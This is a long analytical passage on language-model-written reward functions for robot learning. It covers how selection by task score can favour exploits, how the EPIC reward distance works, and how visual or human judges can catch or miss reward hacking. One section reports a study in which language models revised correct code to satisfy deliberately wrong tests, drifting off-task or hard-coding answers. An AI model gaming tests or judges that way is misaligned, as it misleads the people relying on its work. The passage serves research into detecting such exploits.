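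A revision loop relies on the assumption that the reward which looks best in a trial will also be best later. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that this assumption can fail because a reward that helps a policy early in training may hold back a competent one. To test this, they saved a policy at several points in training and trained identical copies from each point for a short period, each on a different reward. They call these short continuations forks, and they used a common task score to determine the winner.

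They repeated the forks and counted a result as reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of them by a clear enough margin. The table shows the reliable winners among three hand-written rewards on two tasks, opening a cabinet and balancing a ball. A and B are two of the cabinet rewards.

| Task and saved policy | Winner after 50 or 100 updates | Winner after 200 or 400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, checkpoint 500 | None | None |
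| Cabinet, checkpoint 1,000 | None | A |
| Cabinet, checkpoint 1,500 | B | A (400 only) |
| Cabinet, checkpoint 2,000 | None | None |
| Ball, checkpoint 30 | Speed (50 only) | Speed (400 only) |
| Ball, checkpoint 100 | None | None |
| Ball, checkpoint 300 | Position and speed (100 only) | Position and speed (200 only) |
| Ball, checkpoint 500 | Distance | None |

On the cabinet task, the reward that reliably wins depends on the fork length. At checkpoint 1,500, the same policy does best with B over a short fork and with A over a longer one. At a fixed fork length, no reliable winner changes between checkpoints. A third reward led at checkpoint 500 for every fork length, which may mean the best reward changed earlier in training, but three of its four margins were below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

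The ball task gives better evidence for the claim. In forks of 50 updates, the speed reward reliably did better at checkpoint 30 and the distance reward at checkpoint 500. But this made no practical difference, because every training schedule that Wu and colleagues compared on this task reached the maximum score.

The standard for reliability is also fairly loose. All the reported win rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests that each test used four forks. If three rewards were equally good, one of them would win at least three of the four forks by chance a third of the time, and only the margin requirement guards against this.

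Wu and colleagues report that the winner among rewards written by a language model changed in 87.5% of cases for one group of cabinet rewards and 50% for another. These rates alone do not show a real change in ranking, because two tests that each picked a winner at random from three rewards would disagree two-thirds of the time. The experiment makes it plausible that the best generated reward depends on the policy's competence, but it does not establish this.

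Switching rewards during training showed some promise. A cabinet policy that began with a dense reward and soon switched to one closer to the task reached an average peak score of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for a policy trained only on the later reward. With eight seeds per method, the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). The same schedule raised the peak from 0.21 to 0.64 with one set of generated rewards, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 with the other.

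Wang and colleagues found that 800-episode trials led to 100% success on KeyCorridor, compared with 40% for 500-episode trials, though with only three seeds each. If a trial ends too early, automatic revision can discard a reward that only needs more training. It can also keep one whose exploit the policy has not yet found, like the angle reward that failed only after 300 million steps. Eureka avoids part of the problem by training every candidate from scratch for longer, which takes much more compute.

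Larger groups of candidates are harder to rank from short forks. On the cabinet task, the method picked the best reward every time from sets of three or five, but only half the time from sets of ten. Ranking also can't help when none of the candidate rewards work. On a cube-stacking task, no schedule reached a peak score above 0.003.

### Repairing one fault without losing the rest

Rewriting a whole reward function can remove a good term along with a bad one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, attribute unstable performance between rounds to such losses. Their system keeps a pool of separate reward terms, combines them in a weighted sum, and can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse. For the arm that holds the cube, such a system could reduce or replace the grasp term while keeping a useful reach term unchanged.

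*R^2E* (2026) also protects successful work by keeping the best complete reward functions as references for later rounds. It leaves open how to learn from failed rewards and when to stop revising. Failed rewards are useful for preventing exploits because they show which mistakes the model has already made. Eureka drops earlier rounds from the conversation, so a term that caused hovering in round one could return in round four.

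Reward functions can also be repaired using preferences between examples of behaviour instead of a success rate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method for rewards that people wrote. The method collects preferences between the behaviour of a policy trained on the faulty reward and that of a reference policy, then corrects the reward only for the steps where it was too high. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a new reward from preferences alone. The method needs a reference policy and someone to judge the comparisons, but it can correct faults that a success rate misses. For example, a person can prefer a pushed box to a thrown one even when both reach the target.

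## Whether selection favours exploits that the score cannot see

Revision worked in the grid worlds because the task score there separated success from failure. When the score cannot separate an exploit from the intended behaviour, the same loop may do harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some generated rewards produce exploits that earn a high task score.
2. Some of these exploits score higher than policies that do the task as intended.
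3. The loop keeps the candidate with the highest score.
4. A search that tries more candidates is therefore more likely to end with an exploit.

### An invented example

Suppose each candidate independently has a 10% chance of producing an exploit, and an exploit always gets the highest score. A search of K candidates then selects an exploit if at least one candidate produces one, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᴷ. This probability is about 81% for the 16 candidates of one Eureka round and more than 99.9% for 80 candidates.

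The 10% rate is made up, since nobody has measured the real one. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that exploits always win, so the table varies that assumption and keeps the rate at 10%.

| Candidates | Exploits always score highest | Exploits score like any other candidate | Honest successes (20% of candidates) outscore exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% | 17% |
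| 16 | 81% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 80 | Over 99.9% | 10% | Almost 0% |

In the last column, the search selects an exploit only if it finds at least one exploit and no honest success, which has probability 0.8ᴷ − 0.7ᴷ. A wide search therefore rarely selects an exploit, because it nearly always finds an honest success.

The kind of score partly determines which column applies. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an exploit can at best tie with a fully reliable honest policy. The robot that threw its package delivered it in 95% of episodes, while the better-aligned policy from the rival system delivered it every time. The throw presumably won Eureka's search because no candidate in that search pushed the package as reliably. A score such as running speed has no fixed maximum, so an exploit that adds speed can keep beating honest policies, however good they are.

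Eureka's candidate rewards may not be independent, because each later round builds on the best reward from the round before. If that reward contains an exploit, most of its variants will probably share it. The rate of exploits may also differ between tasks. If one task in ten has an exploit in every candidate and the other tasks have none, the average rate is 10%, but trying more candidates doesn't change the chance of selecting an exploit on any task.

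### A robot dog that dragged its hip

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) argued in *DrEureka* that a policy can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting the robot's motors or moving unnaturally. They expected this to steer the language model towards rewards that lack safety terms such as a penalty on motor torque. DrEureka extends Eureka to policies that will run on real robots, where such behaviour could break the hardware.

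They tried to fix this by changing the prompt. In the safety instruction for a four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 metres per second, they wrote that the policy would be deployed in the real world and should be steady. They also asked for a torso height near 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. They did not change the scoring or selection.

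Ma and colleagues tested the instruction by running the reward search with and without it, then training a policy on each final reward. They trained both policies without randomized physics, which is commonly used to prepare policies for real hardware.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without it | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

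The policy from the prompt without the instruction made the simulated robot run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. Under the same policy, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The task score for each step was exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed. A constant speed of 1.83 metres per second scores 0.89 per step and a constant 1.70 scores 0.70, so the dragging policy would score about 28% more. If the two rewards had been candidates in the same search, the one that failed on the real robot would have scored higher. The margin is uncertain because the simulated speeds had standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.11.

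The two generated rewards show how the instruction worked. In shortened form they are:

```
without = exp(-(v - 2)**2 / 2) - 0.25 * action_change - 0.25 * turning_speed

with    = exp(-abs(v - 2)) * exp(-5 * height_error) * exp(-5 * tilt)
          * joints_within_limits * exp(-0.1 * action_change)
```

No term in the first reward depends on the torso's height, so lowering the body does not directly reduce it. The second reward multiplies its terms, so a poor value for any one of them reduces the whole reward. Speeding up from 1.70 to 1.83 metres per second raises the speed term by about 14%, but letting the torso sink by 3 centimetres lowers the height term by the same percentage. A drop of 15 centimetres would cut the reward by more than half.

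This experiment supports the claim that an exploit can outscore a better policy, but it is weaker evidence that selection removes safety terms. The reward written without the instruction still penalized abrupt actions and fast turning, so five rounds of selection had not removed every such term. Ma and colleagues also do not report whether candidates with more safety terms appeared in that search and lost. The model may never have written a term for torso height, because nothing in the short prompt suggested one.

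The search with the instruction produced a reward that kept all the requested terms, even though it picked the winner using the same score. A clear prompt can therefore preserve requested terms despite selection on the score, at least in this case. But the instruction described a particular posture, so the experiment does not show that a general request to be safe would have been enough.

Another remedy is to change the score. For a robot hand that rotates a cube, the simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds. DrEureka capped the speed that counted towards the score at 0.25 radians per second, so a wildly spinning cube could not outscore one turning steadily at that speed. The cap gives the two cubes equal scores without penalizing the faster one, so it moves the case from the first column of the invented example towards the second.

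The original Eureka experiments include a milder conflict between score and preference. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos of a running humanoid. One policy came from Eureka's best automatic reward and the other from a reward revised using a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second policy, although it ran a little slower. The highest score can therefore go to behaviour that most viewers like less, though the faster policy is not clearly an exploit, because the task was to run as fast as possible.

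### What the loop keeps, and what a wider search changes

Most published methods choose rewards by the task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists selection rules for 12 methods, eight of which rank candidates by the benchmark's score. Some of these eight keep a varied population of rewards during the search, which gives a lower-scoring candidate without an exploit time to improve. At least two of those, RF-Agent and REvolve, still return the highest-scoring candidate at the end.

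Selection also happens within each training run. In the benchmark's experiments, the code graded each policy up to 20 times during training on most tasks, and the benchmark's version of Eureka scored each reward by its policy's best result. A search with 40 candidates therefore had up to 800 chances to record a high score. These chances are far from independent, because policies from the same run resemble each other, but an exploit that appears only briefly can still determine which reward is selected.

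The same study varied the width of the search directly. It ran Eureka on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and divided the 80 candidates in each search into rounds in different ways. At one extreme, the language model wrote all 80 in a single round without feedback. At the other, it wrote one candidate and revised it 79 times. The researchers also looked at the first 16 candidates of the runs.

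With 16 candidates, the arrangement made little difference on seven of the tasks. On three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst. With 80 candidates, the success rates of one round without feedback and five rounds of 16 differed by an average of 0.01. Trying many rewards and keeping the best can therefore raise the score about as much as revising them.

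The experiment cannot show whether wider searches select more exploits, because it measured only the winners' task success and did not compare how winners from wide and narrow searches behaved. On Meta-World, an episode counts as a success if the robot meets the test on at least one step, so an object that passes briefly through its target would count. Many of the tasks are also easy enough that a policy can reach the maximum score without an exploit, so exploits could not score higher.

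### Distance from the reference reward

Another way to look for growing exploitation is to check whether generated rewards move away from the reference reward as the loop continues. Comparing reward values directly would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the values but not which policy is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which is designed to ignore such differences and compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

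EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s is a state, a is an action, and s′ is the next state. S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. Adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R leaves the standard form unchanged, because the terms inside the average cancel it.

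EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Perfectly correlated rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71 and exactly opposite rewards 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either. Two different functions can therefore have a distance of 0, which is why *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls EPIC a pseudometric rather than a metric.

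*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between the reference reward and the best generated reward of each round. It compared four methods on ten Meta-World tasks, with ten searches for each of the 40 pairs of method and task. Between the first and fifth rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one pair, rose significantly in ten, and showed no significant change in the other 29.

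Chance is unlikely to explain all ten increases. The study used a sign test, which counts how many of the ten searches moved in each direction. The result is significant if at least nine move the same way, which would happen by chance in about one pair out of 40. However, the four methods share the same tasks, so the pairs are not fully independent.

The changes were also small. No method's average distance rose by more than 0.06. Eureka's was about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. An increase from 0.20 to 0.26 means the correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.86. On four simulated tasks (running, hopping, swimming and reaching), the distance rose for two methods, stayed flat for one and fell for the other.

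So revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference. This does not show that exploitation increased, because a reference reward is not the same as the intended behaviour. The same study found reference rewards that a humanoid could satisfy by rocking in place, and moving away from such a reward could be an improvement. The researchers did not test whether Meta-World's reference rewards could be exploited like this, but each one is only one designer's way of guiding a robot through the task, and a generated reward can guide it differently and work just as well.

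The choice of transitions matters even more. The researchers sampled them from a competent policy, which on Meta-World was a script that performs the task properly. Such a policy may never visit the states an exploit depends on. For example, one reward function for lifting the cube might reward height only while both fingers touch the cube, and another might reward height alone. The two give the same reward in every state of a careful lift, so their EPIC distance is 0, but only the second rewards the robot for flicking the cube into the air.

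Harmless edits can also increase the distance. EPIC removes only potential-based shaping, and most generated terms are not potential-based. A new one-time bonus for gripping the cube, for example, could increase the distance without encouraging unwanted behaviour.

The standard form of EPIC pairs states at random, including pairs that no robot could move between in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this because it tests learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values can be inaccurate. Generated reward code isn't learned from data, but a term for the distance covered in one step would still give absurd values for a jump across the table.

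A reward's distance from the human-written reward also had almost no correlation with the trained policy's benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on the other four tasks.

### Eureka's weak correlation with human rewards

Eureka's rewards raise a similar suspicion, because many of them outperformed the human-written ones while correlating weakly with them. Ma and colleagues trained a policy on each Eureka reward, then calculated the Eureka and human-written rewards for every transition in that training run. The average correlation was lower for more complex robots. In a few cases it was negative even though the Eureka reward did much better on the task score.

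Unlike the Meta-World sample, this one comes from the policy's own training, so it would include any exploit that the policy found. But it also includes the clumsy movements of early training. The calculation also does not appear to remove shaping, so two rewards with the same best policy could correlate weakly. Correlation also drops when one reward rises steeply at the end and the other rises steadily, even if both rank the states in the same order.

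The paper prints two of the negatively correlated rewards in full. One is the cabinet-opening reward described earlier, which had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward. Compared with a policy trained on the success test alone, the policy trained on this reward showed about 12 times as much improvement as the policy trained on the human reward. The policy can hardly collect this reward without opening the drawer, so the negative correlation is not evidence of a fake success. It might reflect an unwanted method, for example if the robot flung the drawer open while the human reward gave points for staying near the handle, but only a recording of the policy could show whether that happened.

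The other reward, for a hand that turns an object, had a correlation of −0.26 and contains what looks like a coding mistake. One term is supposed to reward fingertips for being close to the object, but the code sets the distance to zero for any fingertip more than 10 centimetres away, so a distant fingertip earns the maximum. A penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is that far away, but it doesn't always cancel the gain. With the rotation term at 1, the total reward is 0.45 when all five fingertips are at 8 centimetres and 0.50 when all five are beyond 10 centimetres.

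The policy still turned the object more successfully than one trained on the human reward. It probably could not exploit the mistake, because a hand that lets go of the object cannot keep turning it. Ma and colleagues present such rewards as design principles that may run counter to human intuition. This one could also be a faulty reward that happened to work, and we cannot tell which from its score or its correlation.

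### An analogy from faulty software tests

A loop could favour exploits through revision as well as selection. The language model rewrites the code in response to the score, so a misleading score could lead it to discard a sound reward. No published experiment has tested this with generated rewards, but a study of ordinary programming is analogous.

*In-context reward hacking* happens when a language model exploits faulty or incomplete feedback while revising its work, without any further training. To study it, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, made two visible tests in each programming problem incorrect by swapping their expected answers. The model wrote a program, then revised it up to eight times, each time after seeing one test that it failed. Hidden tests checked whether the program was still correct.

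All six models lost accuracy as they revised, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stronger models have since replaced. Sometimes a model started with a correct program and broke it to satisfy a wrong test. For most of the models, the most common error was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the program gradually shifts to solving a different problem. Models less often wrote the wrong answers directly into the code, although this made up about half of one model's errors after further training. Drift is harder to spot because the program still looks like a genuine attempt.

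Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the number of hacking errors in that model from 229 to 855. When the training data also included examples with incorrect tests, the number was 85.

A reward designer that receives a flawed task score is in a similar position, with two differences. The swapped tests contradicted the written problem, so a model could have detected the error by comparing them. A task score that counts a thrown box as a success is incomplete, but a 95% success rate does not contradict the instruction to push. The model in the programming study also revised a single program at a time, with no competition between candidates. The result makes it plausible that revision can spread an exploit, but it does not show how often this happens with rewards.

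### Whether exploits survive, multiply or become harder to see

The selection argument can support three claims, the weakest of which is that exploits survive the loop. The evidence for this claim is good. The policy that threw its package and the one that dragged its hip both came from rewards that a search had selected by task score. More rounds do not remove such a reward unless another candidate scores higher.

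A stronger claim is that exploits become more common as the search grows wider or longer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a similar hypothesis, that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Its human ratings do not compare early rounds with late ones or narrow searches with wide ones. The invented example shows that a wider or longer search could make exploits either more or less common, depending on how well honest policies score.

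Researchers could settle this by repeating the 80-candidate comparison on tasks where the score is known to miss exploits, such as delivering the package or making the humanoid walk. They would save the policy from every candidate and have people judge its behaviour without knowing its source. For the package, the simulator could also record whether the hands stayed on the box. If exploits were more common among the winners than among all candidates, selection would be favouring them. Comparing one large round with many small ones would separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting, because the large round involves no feedback.

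The experiment would need more searches than these studies usually run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of winners that are exploits, it would need about 60 searches at each of the two widths. The benchmark study used about 2,200 GPU-hours to run 93 humanoid searches of 40 policies each. At that rate, 120 searches of 80 policies each would take about 5,700 GPU-hours.

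The remaining claim is that exploits become harder to notice. The known cases are easy to see on video, but researchers can only report the exploits they have noticed. Selection by task score alone does not favour subtle exploits over obvious ones, since both receive the same score. That could change once a person or a model watches the videos and rejects suspicious policies, because the remaining exploits would be the ones the viewer missed. Testing this would require counting the exploits the viewer misses in early and late rounds, using a measurement that does not depend on the viewer, such as the record of contact with the box.

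## Judging the behaviour as well as the score

When a revision loop ranks rewards by task score, a reward that leads a policy to throw a package can rank as high as one that leads it to push the package, as long as both get it to the target. One remedy is to judge the trained policies' behaviour and use that judgment to choose which reward to keep. The judge can be a person or a *visual judge*, a vision-language model that grades images of what the policy did. Other methods check new rewards against recordings of earlier runs, or use a language model to work out a new score from the task description.

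### A robot that leaned on the package

RDA, the Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues, follows the same cycle as Eureka but ranks rewards differently. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package, and writes a reward based on them. After training, GPT-5 examines three recorded episodes of each policy, using still images and a log of the reward terms. It gives each subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, and explains the mark. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average mark.

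In one round of the package task, the humanoid crouched behind the box, leaned its torso on it and pushed it towards the target. GPT-5 gave 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box. It noted the leaning, and that the hand-contact term was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. It concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it, and rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact from both hands. The main changes to the code, in shortened form, were:

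```
contact(hand) = exp(-5 * distance(hand, centre of rear face)) * behind_box(hand)
both_hands    = min(contact(left), contact(right))

forward_motion = forward_motion * both_hands
progress       = progress * both_hands
```

Because of the `min`, moving the box earns almost nothing if either hand is far from it. The same change discourages throwing, since the factor falls below 0.01 once the box is a metre from the hands. However, GPT-5's notes list no change to the success bonus, so throwing the box could probably still earn it.

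Eureka's numerical feedback would also have included a low hand-contact term. The images showed that it was low because the robot was pushing with its torso.

The new code still measures nearness rather than touch. A hand hovering 5 centimetres behind the centre of the rear face scores about 0.77, while a hand pressed flat against the face 20 centimetres to one side scores about 0.36. A policy could therefore keep pushing with its torso while holding its hands close to the centre of the face. Lee and colleagues do not report this, but it would be hard to spot in still images, and the log would show a high value for contact.

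The success rate on this task reached 1.0 within the first two rounds of the search. Alignment with the instruction started at 0.30 and rose to 0.68 by the fourth or fifth round (the paper's text and caption give different rounds).

The paper describes dividing GPT-4.1's five-point ratings by 5 to get alignment scores, which would make the lowest possible score 0.2. Some of its averages are close to 0, which is possible only if a rating of 1 became 0. If so, alignment rose from about 2.2 to 3.7 on the five-point scale. The grading instructions define 2 as mostly incorrect and 4 as mostly correct, so the final policies still departed from the instruction in some way.

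Averaging the subtask marks can also hide a serious violation. The seven marks for the leaning robot average 0.64. If a robot that threw the box got full marks on five subtasks and 0 on the two about pushing, it would score higher, with an average of 0.71. RDA's prompt partly guards against this by telling GPT-5 to treat every subtask after a failed one as failed, unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

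### How much the judge contributed

Lee and colleagues added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, delivering the package and plugging in a charger.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Eureka, with training that continues from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The same, with analysis of recorded episodes | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

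The analysis of recorded episodes accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment, but much of that gain may have little to do with exploits. Eureka never plugged in the charger, and GPT-4.1's scale depends partly on whether the robot reaches the goal. RDA's alignment exceeded Eureka's by 0.67 on the charger task and 0.38 on the package task, so nearly two-thirds of the average difference comes from the charger task.

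The success rate of 1.00 for the full system is also doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives RDA's success as 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package, an average of about 0.83. The result without subtasks is the same, so splitting the task up may not have improved success.

The charger task includes a clear case of hovering under a generated reward. One policy gripped the charger, carried it to the socket and held it there for the rest of the episode. GPT-5 identified that the reward had levelled off near the socket, so pushing further earned the policy little extra reward. Among other changes, it added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. Eureka would also have detected the failure from the success rate of 0, but that rate would not have shown how close the robot had come.

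### What a judge can see

A visual judge can only help if the images show what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides evidence on this by comparing the human ratings described earlier with the benchmark's score for the same episode, for each group of tasks. The raters judged whether the robot had completed the task. The groups include Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding a patient, and Gym MuJoCo, in which simple simulated bodies run, hop or balance.

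| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The study takes the two low correlations as a sign that visual checks are unreliable, but the averages suggest different causes. On Assistax, people rated the robots higher than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often could not tell whether the tool was touching the right place. A visual judge would probably have the same difficulty. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.76.

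On HumanoidBench, people's ratings of the robots were lower than the benchmark's scores. Part of this disagreement arises because policies can exploit the benchmark's reference reward, as the scripted policies did. A judge that disagreed with the score on these tasks could therefore be right, and the purpose of using a judge is to catch cases where the score is wrong.

On policies with high benchmark scores, ratings from the study's visual judge, Claude Opus 5, differed from the score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings differed from the score by about 0.23 at every level of performance. Rejecting high-scoring exploits would increase the difference for both the judge and the human raters, so the judge probably made additional mistakes on good policies. Such mistakes matter because a search has to choose between its best candidates.

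The judge was also limited by the images it saw, which in the study's searches were 20 frames from each episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, that is about one frame every 50 steps, so a brief blow can fall between two frames. Even a frame taken at the right moment would not show that the scratching robot was pressing with more than 3 kilonewtons.

The camera angle can also hide the outcome. The visual judge graded some clips with this problem, and the researchers noticed only when people looked at the clips. The researchers then rendered those clips again. Human raters could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. RDA's prompts do not give GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 this option, so the models must return a number even when the images do not show the answer.

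### Whether policies could come to satisfy the judge instead

RDA trains the policy on the reward code, not on the judge's marks. But the loop picks the candidate with the highest mark, from as many as 40 on a humanoid task. It can therefore select a policy that only looks right in the images, much as Eureka can select one that only passes the success test.

One possible example is the basketball policies that GPT-4.1 rated perfect even though they never scored. Lee and colleagues write that, on this task, rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from exploring throws at the basket. If the robot caught the ball but did not throw it properly, the perfect rating was a mistake. Nobody tested whether GPT-5 made the same mistake during the search, so the result is better evidence of a faulty grader than of a search exploiting one.

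The grader is also not independent of the judge that guided the search. GPT-4.1 is an earlier model from the same company as GPT-5, so the two may miss the same problems. GPT-5 also relied on the log of reward terms, so a badly written contact term could distort its assessment as well as the policy's training. People did not rate the final policies for alignment.

However, a wider search also raised RDA's success rate, which the benchmark's own test measures. On the package and charger tasks, RDA reached an alignment of 0.46 and a success rate of 0.20 with one candidate per round, and 0.84 and 1.00 with eight. The success rate should not have risen so much if the wider search mainly found policies that fooled the judge. The increase is large even if the true final success rate is 0.83. An exploit could still satisfy both the judge and the success test.

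A stronger test would record the force on each hand in every round and ask people to rate the policies without knowing which round each came from. If the judge's marks rose while the forces and the human ratings fell, the search would be exploiting the judge.

### People as judges

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues removed the task score from Eureka and had a person write comments to guide a humanoid towards running. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16.

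The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for jumping. The next policy alternated its legs but walked like a duck, with its torso very low. GPT-4 then penalized a low torso, and the robot began hopping on one foot. In the fourth reward, GPT-4 discouraged uneven use of the legs but left out the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for the penalty back, and GPT-4 restored it in the fifth and last reward.

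The fourth reward was corrected by reading the code, not by watching the robot. The code also contained faults that nobody mentioned. Its penalty for jumping summed a reading across all the robots in the simulation and subtracted the same total from each one, so a robot that jumped lost no more than one that did not. The term for alternating legs rewarded the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could earn the reward by holding a fixed pose. These faults may help explain why the person had to correct the gait so many times.

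The outcome was still good, since most of the 20 students in the comparison described earlier preferred this policy. But they all judged the same pair of policies, so the study doesn't show how often written feedback produces a better gait.

REvolve uses human preferences to select rewards as well as to give feedback on them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it as targeting tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a number. People compare pairs of videos, and the system converts their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 76% chance of winning a comparison. The system also adds people's criticisms to the prompt for later rewards.

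REvolve was the strongest published method in most of that study's comparisons, but the researchers ran an automatic version that ranks candidates by the benchmark's score. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the value of human preferences. Elo ratings are also only relative, so if every candidate behaves badly, the least bad one still gets the highest rating.

### Repairing a reward from preferences

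REvolve uses preferences to choose between whole reward functions, whereas *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses them to correct a single one. The method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A neural network computes g, and training fits it to preferences between episodes from the current policy and episodes from the reference policy. The model assumes that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

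1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total repaired rewards of the two episodes.

Suppose the written reward gives a throw 10 and a push 8. The formula then predicts that a person will prefer the throw 88% of the time. If people actually prefer the push, the method could raise the reward for the push or lower the reward for the throw. It penalizes any correction to the preferred episode, which favours lowering the reward for the throw. A correction of −4 reduces the throw's reward to 6, and the formula then predicts an 88% preference for the push. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method penalizes corrections to both episodes, so it tends to leave sound parts of the reward unchanged.

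The researchers tested the method on four problems with faulty rewards written by people. One problem rewarded a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block a slip road so that other vehicles could not join the motorway. In all four, the repaired reward produced better behaviour than the reference policy. The researchers also proved that, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences and perfect training, and its guarantee offers little protection if the reference policy is poor.

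The benefit of repairing a reward did not always last. In a task of giving insulin to a simulated patient, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, possibly because the policy found errors in the reward that the comparisons had not exposed.

The preferences in these experiments also came from a simulation based on the true reward, so they reflected everything that reward measures, including quantities a person could not see on video. The experiments therefore show that the correction works when the judgments are informative, but they do not test whether people could make such judgments.

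### Recorded runs and scores written by a model

Some checks need no images, such as the comparison of recorded successes and failures in CARD, a framework by Sun and colleagues. This check can reject a bad reward before any training, but it depends on the success test that labelled the episodes. If the recorded successes are throws and the failures are careful pushes that stopped short, the check could reject a reward that correctly favours pushing. If a person relabelled the throws as failures, the same check would screen later rewards for that exploit.

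It is unclear how often such checks reject anything. While developing its method, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether each new reward scored a script that performs the task higher than random movements. None of roughly 600 rewards failed, and the researchers dropped the test. Random movements are probably too easy to beat. Comparing the script with a recorded exploit would be a harder test.

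*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, which has the language model produce the score as well as the reward code. LEARN-Opt receives a written description of the system and the task, but not the simulator's code or an existing task score. After training, it derives its own performance measures from the description, applies them to the recorded states and actions, and ranks the rewards. The paper reports results comparable to or better than Eureka's.

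A derived score could be stricter than the benchmark's. Given the instruction to maintain contact with the package, a model could count the steps on which both hands touched it, so a throw would score badly. But the score can only cover what the description mentions and the recording contains, and a model that misreads the task may make the same mistake in both the reward and the score. Cardenoso and Caarls also find that the average candidate fails, and they recommend several runs to find a good one. If the derived score has a gap, more runs make it more likely that a candidate will exploit it.

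### Which exploits each check can catch

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual judge (RDA) | Throwing the package or leaning on it | Excessive force, or hands that hover without touching |
| Written comments from a person (Eureka) | Squat jumps, hopping, or a penalty missing from the code | Faults that do not show in the video or in a quick reading of the code |
| Human preferences between videos (REvolve) | Behaviour that looks worse than another candidate's | An exploit that all the candidates share |
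| Preference-based repair | An exploit that compares badly with the reference policy | An exploit that the reference policy shares, or one that appears only after further training |
| Ranking of stored episodes (CARD) | A reward that favours recorded failures | An exploit that the success test counts as a success |
| Score derived from the description (LEARN-Opt) | A violation of a written requirement that the recorded data can reveal | Anything the description leaves out |

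Excessive force is hard to detect from images alone, so *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving visual judges the relevant measurements. Its two methods show the judge simulator states as well as frames. But neither method consistently produced policies that were both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks. One likely reason is that the methods ranked candidates by task completion or by the reference reward, neither of which requires a robot to move naturally.
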